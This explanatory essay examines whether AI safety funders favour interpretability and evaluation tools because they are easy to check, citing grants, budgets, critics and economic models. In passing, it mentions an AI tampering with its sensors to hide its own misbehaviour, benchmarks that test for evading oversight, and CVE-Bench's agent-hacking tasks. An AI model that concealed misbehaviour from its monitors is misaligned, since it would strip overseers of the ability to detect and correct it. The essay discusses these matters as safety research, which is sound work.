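# Do funders of AI safety infrastructure favour interpretability and evaluation tools because they are easy to measure?

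## What AI safety infrastructure is and what makes a grant easy to check

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues aims that nobody gave it. Research infrastructure is what many researchers share to do this work, such as software, datasets, benchmarks, test environments, pools of study participants and computing access. Foundations and governments pay for much of it. Some researchers complain that these funders favour tools for interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings) and evaluation (testing what a model can do or tends to do) because a funder can describe such a tool before paying for it and confirm afterwards that it was delivered. They say that research without an obvious product gets too little money. Defenders of the funders answer that measurable work is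 often better value for money, and some people in the field think that even the favoured tools are underfunded.

### A library, a benchmark and a feature dictionary

The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, a free library of ready-made code for testing AI models. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with fraud, for example, supplies a set of test tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, gives it tools such as a command line where the test needs them, applies the scoring rule and logs every step. Without a common library, each team has to write this code again, and small differences in the code make results hard to compare. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations (2025) encouraged applicants to build on Inspect for a similar reason: a test that fits a widely used library is easier for other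 people to run.

A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of tests. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), for example, collects 40 critical security holes in real web applications. For each hole, the team built a sealed copy of the vulnerable application and reproduced a working attack to prove that the hole was real, which typically took 5 to 24 hours of labour. An AI agent then tries to break in, with either a short description of the hole or none. A grading program checks whether the agent has managed any of eight listed kinds of damage, such as crashing the site or reading a secret table in its database. Anyone can download the package, run a model on it and get a percentage score for under $100. The best agents of March 2025 exploited up to 13% of the holes. By February 2026, according to results collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the original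 version.

A feature dictionary takes more explaining. When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and a single number in that list rarely tells a human reader much. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite the list, x, as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, the d's are the directions, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is present. There are many more directions than numbers in x, but training pushes nearly all the f's to zero, so only a few directions are active for any given word. People, or more often another language model, then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. The labelled directions make up the dictionary. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024 for the company's open Gemma 2 models, is a well-known source of such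 dictionaries. A researcher can type in a sentence and see which directions become active, or strengthen one direction and see how the model's answers change.

Each of these tools is a legible deliverable, a product that a funder can describe in advance and a non-specialist can check afterwards. But this check can miss faults in the product. In March 2025 a programme officer could have confirmed that CVE-Bench had its 40 tasks, its grading code and its paper, but auditors later found faults in how the original version judged success. *CyberEvolver* reports that a second version fixed these faults, and that a further revision stopped counting a file upload as a successful attack and instead required the agent to run its own code on the server. The problem is worse in interpretability, where a dictionary is easy to inspect as a product but hard to assess as science. Open Philanthropy complained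 in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants in technical AI safety, that interpretability researchers don't agree on how to measure progress or on what evidence a claim about a model's internals requires.

### The work that critics think goes short

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. A typical question is what exactly it would mean for an agent to accept being switched off. The output is a definition, a theorem or an argument, and few people can judge its worth quickly.

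A multi-agent environment is a simulated setting in which several AI systems, often serving different people, interact, for example by bargaining, trading or sharing a resource. It is software, so a funder can check that it runs. Deciding how to score it is harder, because people disagree about what outcome is good for the whole group.

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Testing these methods requires human participants, who might judge a debate between two models about a text the participants have not read. Recruiting and paying them is slow, and even a careful study can show no clear effect.

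Governance tooling means technical products for making or enforcing rules on AI, such as incident databases and methods of verifying how much computing power a company has used. A funder may be able to check the product fully, but its value depends on regulators and companies adopting it, which no grantee can promise.

### Two meanings of "legible"

The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes governments that imposed fixed surnames, uniform measures and forests planted in rows so that officials could count and tax from a distance, and that destroyed useful local arrangements in the process. A funder could make a similar mistake by publishing criteria that lead researchers to reshape their plans. A funder could also leave the plans unchanged but pick the easily checked projects from a pile of applications. That mistake is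 closer to an older joke often told alongside Scott's account, in which a drunk looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing writer on AI risk, uses "legible" in a different sense. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a safety problem legible when company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to deploy a system while it remains unsolved. Dai expects problems that are obscure to leaders to be obscure to funders too, but how well leaders understand a problem can differ from how easily a funder can check work on it. Any minister can understand the danger of an AI that helps someone make a pathogen, yet some of the research needed may have no product that anyone can specify. A grantee can also promise an easily checked dataset about a problem that no minister has heard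 of. The charge against funders concerns products, so legibility bias here means funding work more than its expected value warrants because its results are easy to specify and check.

### One grant, from call to renewal

The call for projects that led to CVE-Bench made a checkable product a condition of eligibility. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving two years later, published it in November 2023 as a request for proposals, a public list of the kinds of project a funder wants to pay for. It wanted benchmarks for AI agents on consequential real-world tasks and expected to pay $0.3 million to $3 million for each. To be eligible, a project had to produce a suite of tasks and the results of testing at least one agent on it. Randomised trials and surveys of experts were ineligible, but researchers planning them could turn to a broader companion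 call on the effects of language models. The benchmark call closed after $25 million in grants, and Coefficient Giving records that the companion call closed after $2 million. The gap is large but proves little by itself, because it could reflect the number and quality of applicants or the cost of building benchmarks.

The same call is evidence against a crude version of the complaint, because Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would give up low running costs, objective scoring, exact reproducibility and a large number of tasks if that gave a truer measure of real-world impact. CVE-Bench is still cheap to run and scored by a program, and it counts each attempt as a success or a failure, where the funder had hoped for partial credit. Computer security may suit this kind of grading, or researchers may drift towards checkable designs even when a funder tells them they need not.

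Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical safety programme, set out in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest. Someone building a benchmark can describe the tasks, the models and the release date in that space, while a theorist may need all of it to explain why the question matters. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 research areas leaned towards what its evaluators already knew, and it set a high bar for conceptual research and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It set the same bar for designing more transparent model architectures, partly, it said, because its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones. That last area is part of interpretability, which funders are said to favour, so what reviewers feel able to judge may matter more than the field a proposal belongs to.

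If the first approach succeeds, an investigator studies the proposal and writes up the case for senior colleagues. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* puts a typical investigation at one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. A concrete product probably helps here too, since colleagues reading the write-up can picture a benchmark more easily than a half-formed theory. The Illinois project passed, and Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks* records an award of $800,000 in January 2024 for work led by the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Open Philanthropy gave $2,937,000 to a similar project at Stanford under the same call.

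Coefficient Giving's reporting requirements are less demanding than the complaint suggests. By default it requires no formal written reports. Its staff commonly check in every six months, by telephone or with a form, to ask about progress and difficulties. Years earlier, Open Philanthropy had explained that its "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, limits the benefit of holding grantees strictly to account. Informal conversations still matter, because what Open Philanthropy learned from them was central to its decisions on renewals. These conversations are easy for a grantee with a public code repository, and easier still for one whose benchmark other people have adopted. Open Philanthropy could point, for example, to benchmarks from the 2023 call that the British and American safety institutes had used to test new models before release.

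Kang and colleagues published CVE-Bench in March 2025 and thanked Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences for their support. In April, Kang received another $265,000 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. Good Ventures, which provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, gave no reason for the second grant, so the timing at most suggests a connection.

### Who pays

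Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, is the most complete public list of philanthropic budgets. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a platform for public grant proposals. Many of the bulletin's totals are estimates, and some overlap because some funders give through others.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025 from public grant lists; 2026 is a plan |
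| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 2026 is an estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | 2025 from a staff member's post; 2026 is a target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 2026 is a ceiling and includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund | no figure | $100M | 2026 is a plan from a job posting |
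| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly Jaan Tallinn's money | $35M | $64M | Published totals; 2026 still open to revision |
| Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round begun in 2026 | $0 | $45M | 2026 is the organisers' expectation |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 2025 is an estimate; 2026 from private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2025 from an announcement; 2026 is an estimate |

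BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund rank below these, with an estimated combined total of roughly $33 million in 2026.

Government money is harder to total. The UK's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects, at up to £1 million each. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) notes that £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI, so not all of it is public money. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge. Manifund lists it as offering university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

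Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 column, so its habits strongly affect any answer. There are three public totals for its 2025 spending, each covering a different range of work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical safety research alone, up from $46 million in 2024. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million, which includes security and field-building. The $409 million in the table is the sum of two whole funds. The $157 million figure is the closest fit for a question about research tools.

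Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth, which gives it a reason to favour projects that are quick to check. But its largest recent bets were on people, and don't look quick to check. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved an initial $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

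### When a tilt is a bias

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two proposals, a benchmark and a theory project, which cost the same. The benchmark has an 80% chance of producing something worth 5 units of progress, so its expected value is 4. The theory project has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100, so its expected value is 5. A funder who picks the benchmark because it is easier to check shows legibility bias and gives up one unit of expected progress. If the theory project's chance were 3%, its expected value would be 3, and the benchmark would be the correct choice. Someone who saw only the award could not tell which case applied.

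Ease of checking also has some value of its own, because it lets a funder stop paying for a failing project and lets other laboratories trust and reuse a result. A grant's total value should include this benefit, counted once. The question is then whether funders favour measurable tools more than their total value justifies. The comparison has to be about the next dollar, since a tenth hacking benchmark is worth less than the first. Shares of grant money by research area cannot answer this alone, because a field could receive ten times as much as another and still be underfunded.

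## The case that funders favour what they can measure

Grant totals alone can't prove a bias, so critics describe how sensible people making ordinary decisions could fill AI safety with checkable work even if other work were worth more. Dan Braun argued in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research, because it rarely has good short-term milestones, which makes proposals very hard to evaluate. He did not accuse grantmakers of negligence, and thought the same was probably true of any research field. A commenter added that perhaps a few dozen people could seriously judge such a proposal, and that most of them have strong opinions and favourite research directions.

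### Alice, Bob and Carol

John Wentworth made a harsher version of this argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, assumes that most of the field works on easy problems rather than the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and tries to explain how it came about.

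The first explanation is Wentworth's selection model, which follows two hypothetical researchers, Alice and Bob. Both have just left computer science degrees and live on short grants or places in a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the instruments people use to check on it could mislead them. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which two AIs argue and a human judges. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter, but that is harder to measure than whether he has produced something.

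This story does not require anyone to be foolish. In one variant, Alice stays with her problem until funders notice that she has no outputs and stop paying her, and Wentworth grants that they are right about her outputs. The tilt towards easy problems comes from repeating such decisions. Suppose 100 researchers start on easy problems and 100 on hard ones, and each year 80% of the first group carry on but only 40% of the second. After three years about 51 and 6 remain, so almost nine in ten of the people still at work are on easy problems, although no funder chose that split.

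Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. Selection explains why tractable work is common, but showing that it is too common requires a separate argument. The story also fits badly with the usual list of neglected fields. Critics elsewhere describe scalable oversight, which includes debate, as underfunded, and their list also includes governance, where Alice takes refuge. If Wentworth is right, selection operates inside every field, favouring the parts of oversight or governance research that yield quick results, and a count of grants by field would miss much of it.

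In a separate model for companies, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI also needs a safety strategy, and hears from two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views can be loosely interpreted as supporting racing, so the company adopts a version of them. The executive selects for convenience, and a convenient idea can still be hard to measure, so this part of the argument applies more to companies than to foundations.

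Wentworth doubts that selection fully explains the pattern, because newcomers seem to drift towards easy problems before anyone has rewarded them for it. Carol, his third character, also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI able to tamper with its sensors could make its own misbehaviour undetectable, leaving researchers with no error to train against and no way to check a fix. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without trusting the sensors at all, but within seconds, seeing nowhere to begin, she flinches and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by adding an assumption that makes the problem tractable, saying that an easier version is useful progress, or hoping that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

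There is little evidence for the flinch. Wentworth admits to speculating about what other people are thinking, and the closest he comes to citing a test is a workshop, run by someone else, in which participants had to solve levels of a puzzle game at the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably assumed something that made the level simpler and insisted that it was impossible otherwise. But if the flinch is common, funders are less responsible for the tilt, because a funder who receives a hundred applications from Carols and none from anyone who understands the hard problem can't correct it by choosing differently. Wentworth blames recruitment more than grantmaking. He thinks the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, bring in people without the technical depth to start on the hard problems, and he would rather recruit at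 about the level of a physics postdoc. Several reviewers rejected both his diagnosis and his remedy.

Better recruits would still need funding. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, who had no solution, pointed out that if it takes years before people can tell that work is good, it is hard to decide whom to fund and hard to persuade others to fund them.

### Problems that leaders cannot see

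In November 2025, Wei Dai went further and gave a reason to think that some popular work does harm. If leaders are holding back a system because of a danger they understand, solving that danger removes their reason to wait. They then release the system sooner, which leaves less time to deal with any dangers they don't yet understand.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that work on highly legible problems, the ones leaders readily understand, has low or even negative expected value because it can bring forward a system's release while less obvious problems remain unsolved. Suppose leaders will hold back a system until researchers can stop it from helping terrorists, which will take five years. A second problem, which no leader has noticed, will take four. Without extra funding, researchers solve both before release. If a funder cuts the first job to three years, the company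 releases the system a year before the second problem is solved. By the same reasoning, getting leaders to understand an obscure problem is almost as good as solving it, because they will then wait for the solution.

Dai offers no data showing that funders overlook the same problems as leaders, but gives examples of legible and obscure problems. Legible problems that do delay releases include stopping a model from helping to build bioweapons or announcing a wish to exterminate humanity. The obscure ones appear in a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that human morality may be largely a product of status games, so an AI that amplified it faithfully could produce frightening results. Another is that AI could give people powers that corrupt their values. Dai also worries that AI systems will be less competent at philosophy than at other things. The follow-up lists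 funders, along with company leaders and policymakers, among the people who may still need these problems explained to them.

In a comment on the original post, Dai argued that work on an obscure problem can turn from good to harmful once that problem becomes widely understood while other problems remain obscure. Dai concluded that organisations should be ready to move on when this happens, despite their own momentum. Most grant programmes would find this difficult, because a research area is easiest to defend to colleagues and donors once everybody sees why it matters.

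Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes a possible historical case. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, where Ngo also worked, developed training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Some of these researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Its advocates presented it as alignment research, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. By Ngo's account, ChatGPT drew on both projects, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Paul Christiano, a leading figure in the work on human feedback, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect with ordinary training on good dialogues. Ngo finds this implausible, because OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a model over a hundred times larger trained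 without it.

Even if Ngo is right about the technique, a company's own staff did this work on the company's own products, whereas a philanthropic grant for a benchmark is less directly connected to any release. Ngo is also not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. The history supports Dai's claim that fixing a fault everyone can see may lead to an earlier product release. Dai's assumption that leaders would otherwise have waited is shakier, and several of Dai's readers doubted it.

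Dai's argument counts against some measurable tools but not all of them. Dai most wants obscure problems to become understood, and a benchmark can do that by demonstrating a danger nobody in power has heard of. Funding a benchmark for bioweapons assistance when every large company already tests for it looks much worse by that standard, and only funding of this kind supports the complaint about funders.

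The researcher tsvibt warns in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025) that the most important alignment problems tend to be illegible, so researchers who work on them find less funding, fewer research posts and fewer mentors. One of tsvibt's suggestions is to make up for this by doing some more legible work on the side.

### Paying for the task that shows

A researcher who follows that advice has to divide their time between two jobs, and economists have a standard model of what happens when an employer can measure only one of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced it with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standard tests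 cover. In the model both effects can occur, because pay influences how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. When Holmström shared the 2016 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016) gave the example of a manager who neglects the company's long-term health because their bonus depends on short-term cash flow.

Now take a grantee who can either write a software library or think about an ill-defined problem, such as what it would mean for an agent to accept being switched off. The funder can see the library and can't see the thinking. In simplified notation, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of visible work is

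reward = (L − s × T) / (1 + N)

L is the value to the funder of one more hour on the library, T is the value of one more hour of thought, and s is the number of hours of thought lost for each extra hour on the library. N grows with the error in measuring the library work and with the grantee's dislike of risk. Suppose N is zero, L is 3 and T is 5. If library work took no time from thinking, s would be 0 and the best reward would be 3. If each extra hour on the library displaces half an hour of thought, the funder gains 3 and loses 2.5, so the best reward falls to 0.5. It reaches zero when s is 0.6. Above that, the funder would do better to discourage work on the library, even though the library is useful and easy to measure.

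Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, using the example of a builder hired to renovate a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care or helpful advice. If the builder can shift attention freely between punctuality and care, and the job is worthless without care, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to stop taking care. A flat fee is then best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without payment by results. That assumption is probably more likely to hold for theorists than for builders, since many theorists would work on their problem anyway.

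Grants reward researchers through renewal rather than payment per unit of output, so the incentive to produce visible results depends on how much they raise the chance of a second grant. A funder can create this incentive unintentionally by being more impressed by some check-in conversations than by others. Leo Gao has suggested a similar explanation, as one of several hypotheses, for why so much research is incremental. On this hypothesis, funders dislike paying for years with no visible output, so researchers divert part of their time to "funder-legible incremental improvements".

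The pressure may be weak at the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose light reporting requirements are closer to the builder's flat fee than to a bonus. The model also depends on work on the library competing with thinking. A researcher who gets ideas by building things may think more productively because of the library. In that case s is negative, and rewarding work on the library also encourages thinking.

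Where the activities compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing the jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. For AI safety, this would mean paying engineers to deliver and maintain tools against firm milestones, and giving theorists long grants with few milestones. Stricter terms for tools than for theory would then be good management, though a single grantee who has promised both would still be a concern.

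### A funder without prejudice

Funding can also tilt heavily towards checkable work even when researchers don't change their behaviour and the funder has no preference for such work. The reasoning comes from labour economics. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) analyses employers who judge two groups of workers by a test that predicts ability better for one group than for the other.

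Imagine a thousand benchmark proposals and a thousand theory proposals. In each group the true value of the projects follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the groups are equally good. The funder will pay for any project whose estimated value is above 1, where 1 stands for what the money would achieve elsewhere. It can't see true value. It sees a score from its reviewers, which is the true value plus a random error. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between projects:

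reliability = Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

A sensible funder discounts unreliable scores, because a very high one is probably partly luck. With an average of 0, the best estimate of a project's value is the reliability multiplied by the score. The variance of true value is 1, so the variance of the scores is 1/reliability and their standard deviation is 1/√reliability. Multiplying every score by the reliability brings that down to √reliability, which is the standard deviation of the estimates. The share of projects with an estimate above 1 is therefore

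P(Z > 1/√reliability)

where Z is a standard normal variable. For benchmarks with reliability 0.8 this is P(Z > 1.118), or 13.2%. For theory with reliability 0.2 it is P(Z > 2.236), or 1.3%. The funder backs about 132 benchmarks and 13 theory projects. The table adds some other quantities that follow from the same assumptions.

| | Benchmarks (reliability 0.8) | Theory (reliability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
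| Standard deviation of the reviewers' error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Score a project needs | 1.25 | 5 |
| Share of proposals funded | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Chance of funding for a project truly worth 2 | 93% | 7% |
| Average true value of funded projects | 1.45 | 1.16 |

A theorist whose idea has a true value of 2, better than about 98% of proposals, has a 7% chance of a grant, while an equally good benchmark has a 93% chance. The theorist has reason to feel badly treated, even though the funder has applied the same rule to everybody. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that when a rational chooser gives equal outcomes to candidates with equal expected ability, candidates with equal true ability get systematically different outcomes. The differences cancel out in Aigner and Cain's labour market, where the group with the less reliable test loses at high scores what it gains at low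 ones and average pay stays the same, but not in grantmaking, because a project just below the bar gets nothing.

The gap between 13.2% and 1.3% therefore doesn't prove that the funder made a mistake. Every rejected theory project had an estimated value of 1 or less, given what the funder knew, so funding more of them would have taken money from something better. Discounting the scores also stops the funder from wasting money. If it took them at face value and funded everything scoring above 1, it would fund 19% of benchmarks and 33% of theory, and the average funded theory project would be worth only 0.49. Lu and Smits (2026) study choosers who take noisy scores at face value in this way in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*. They prove that with a fixed bar, more noise never reduces the total loss from wrong decisions. They also warn that a gap in average results between two groups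 could come from a difference in true value, in noise or in the bar, and that the gap alone doesn't show which.

That warning applies to testing for bias by comparing the average results of finished grants. In the example, funded theory projects are worth 1.16 on average and funded benchmarks 1.45, although both faced the same bar, so a lower average for theory doesn't show that the funder was too generous to it. The useful comparison is between the weakest funded projects in each group. If the weakest funded theory project usually turns out better than the weakest funded benchmark, the funder has set a higher bar for theory.

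Such a bias could be hard to spot in the totals, because most of the gap between benchmarks and theory would exist without it. Under the fair rule, the funder would support 132 of every thousand benchmark projects and 13 of every thousand theory projects. If it required an estimate of 1.5 for theory but still only 1 for benchmarks, it would support 0.4 theory projects per thousand, which is a severe cut for theorists.

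Critics can still dispute the example's assumption that both groups have the same spread of true value. Wentworth would deny it, since he thinks nearly everything depends on a few hard problems. If the standard deviation of theory's true value were 2, with reliability still at 0.2, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 2 × √0.2, or 0.894. This is the same as for benchmarks, so the funder should then back 13.2% of theory proposals too. A funder who still backed only 1.3% would be making a large mistake, but the numbers of grants would be the same as in the original example, where 1.3% is the right share. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much better the best theory is than the average, which nobody has measured.

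Critics can also argue that funders partly choose how reliably they judge proposals. At a reliability of 0.2, the thousand theory proposals yield a total of about 2 units of value beyond what the same money would achieve elsewhere. If better reviewers raised reliability to 0.5, the total would be about 25, and with perfect knowledge it would be 83. A funder should therefore be willing to pay a good deal for people who can judge theory, and one that doesn't try to improve its judgement may be at fault even if each of its decisions is correct on the evidence it has. Neglect can also lead to more neglect. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) notes that when a group has rarely been chosen in the past, the chooser has less data about it and so makes noisier estimates. A foundation that has funded few theorists has had little chance to learn how to recognise good ones.

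### What each mechanism predicts

These mechanisms can all operate at once, and nearly all lead to a portfolio heavy in tools. Their expected effects on renewals and on who applies differ more. The last row of the table describes legibility bias in the strict sense, where a funder sets a higher bar for work that is hard to check.

| Mechanism | Portfolios | Renewals | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
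| Selection (Wentworth) | The share of easy work rises with researchers' years in the field, inside every field | People with visible results continue, and people without them leave or change topic | Newcomers propose a wider range of work than veterans |
| Flinching (Wentworth) | The tilt exists from the first round, even under funders who ask for no milestones | Similar renewal rates for both kinds of work | Few proposals on hard problems even when a call invites them, and more from people with deep technical training |
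| Obscure problems (Dai) | Money follows dangers that leaders already discuss, whether or not the work has a checkable product | Support continues after a problem becomes widely understood | People with obscure problems spend the proposal explaining why the problem matters |
| Competing tasks (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Mixed projects deliver their software and shrink their theory | The shift is larger where renewal depends on output, and small under long, flat grants | Theorists add a tool or dataset to their plans |
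| Unequal evidence, same bar (Aigner and Cain) | A large tilt that narrows when expert reviewers join | The gap shrinks, because the first grant has supplied evidence | Theorists with a track record do much better than unknown ones |
| A higher bar for theory | The weakest funded theory outperforms the weakest funded tools | Theory needs better results than tools to continue | Strong theorists are turned down, find money elsewhere and succeed |

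Unequal evidence could also lead to fewer and weaker theory applications. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) describes an earlier model in which candidates whose quality is harder to observe make less effort, because effort does less to improve how good they appear. Theorists who expect an excellent idea to have a 7% chance of funding might write hasty proposals or none. The funder could then fairly reject the weaker theory proposals it received, so their low quality wouldn't show that the complaint is wrong.

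The entries on renewals and applicants are the most useful for telling the mechanisms apart, but they need records that funders seldom publish, especially of rejected proposals. Counts of existing research are easier to find but can mislead. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field funded by Coefficient Giving, Arb Research tries to include early and illegible projects but admits that it generally fails and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". A count of the projects listed would therefore lean towards measurable work even if every funder were impartial.

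## The case that measurable tools deserve the money

### Easy problems can be the right ones

Wentworth acknowledged that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, and some of his readers think they often are. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, or how much progress each extra unit of effort brings. A problem ten times as important as another is still the worse choice if the same effort makes less than a tenth as much progress on it. The reviewer agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy, but read most of the post as a complaint that the average alignment researcher doesn't share Wentworth's taste for physics-like theory. The reviewer also thought Wentworth had some facts wrong, such as the technical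 background of people on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

In the discussion under the post, Leo Gao used the history of AI to argue that a field can also do well when most of its work is weak. For years, sceptics said that neural networks learned only the surface patterns of language, so making them larger would not bring real intelligence any closer. They were partly right about the shallowness, and Gao thinks at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contribute nothing to general AI. Yet the field advanced alarmingly fast. Bad incentives and many bad papers therefore don't prove that a field contains no good work.

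Wentworth replied that he did not object to a high proportion of weak work, but to the weak work in alignment also being the most popular. Gao answered that this had long been true of AI in general, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale. Pressed further, Wentworth conceded that interpretability is much closer to what he would want from a healthy field, and that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expects. He was far harsher about scalable oversight, which he considers basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. A funder who took his advice would not move money from interpretability to oversight studies, which is what other critics want.

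Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel shares some of Wentworth's concerns. He helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praises, and he believes that mathematical research on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial. But he called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly. He finds sparse autoencoders exciting, thinks research on debate is vitally important, and suspects that alarming demonstrations influence policy far more than long conceptual essays. He also worries that insulting other researchers makes theory harder to promote. He thinks theory may well come too late or fail altogether while mainstream ideas succeed, which is a reason to fund both.

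The critics' best answer concerns where the next grant would achieve most. Someone replying to Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that mainstream work is valuable but argued that it is now much less neglected than theory, so an additional researcher achieves less there. Tractability is also hard to estimate for problems that few people have seriously tried to solve. A commenter made a similar point against Wentworth's example, in which Alice gives up on eliciting latent knowledge after a few months. The commenter thought that people too often stop at the first apparent hurdle and then declare a whole approach hopeless.

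### Tests that feed decisions

Evaluations can be useful without solving any part of alignment. Open Philanthropy explained its 2025 funding call on capability evaluations by pointing to a disagreement among experts. Some expect AI agents to outperform human professionals at almost every task soon, while others expect a modest effect in a few areas. Both sides can still accept an "if-then commitment", in which a developer promises to take a particular step if its model crosses a set threshold, such as pausing the training of more powerful models until it has better safeguards. Someone who thinks the threshold is decades away gives up little by agreeing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Promises of this kind depend on somebody being able to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

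Open Philanthropy doubted that anybody could reliably test AI models for dangerous capabilities, for three reasons. First, the existing tests were too easy or covered too few dangers. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, a Claude model had already matched or beaten people in two of five categories. Second, researchers understood little about how capabilities grow with a model's size or with later additions such as better prompts and tools, so a result showed what a model could do when tested but gave little idea of what would come next. Third, outside evaluators had trouble getting access to models, and tighter security would make access harder.

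Open Philanthropy asked for new benchmarks with tasks tied to a specific route to catastrophe, such as automated AI research, evading human oversight or a complete cyberattack. High scores had to correspond to high performance in the real world. The tasks would probably have to challenge world-class experts for days, and some questions had to stay private so that a model could not have seen the answers in training. A funder who cared only about easy checking would have had no reason to ask for most of this, since these requirements make a benchmark slower to build and its quality harder to judge.

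The results do reach people with some influence over releases. The British and American safety institutes ran LAB-Bench and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. But a test has no effect if the company would make the same decision regardless of the result. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones. If companies hold back half of the models that fail, the test stops 4% of all releases. If they hold back one in twenty, it stops 0.4%, so the same test is a tenth as useful. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a funder's statement of priorities, restricts support to projects that might help delay or avert an unaligned superintelligence, which a test can do only if somebody acts on its results.

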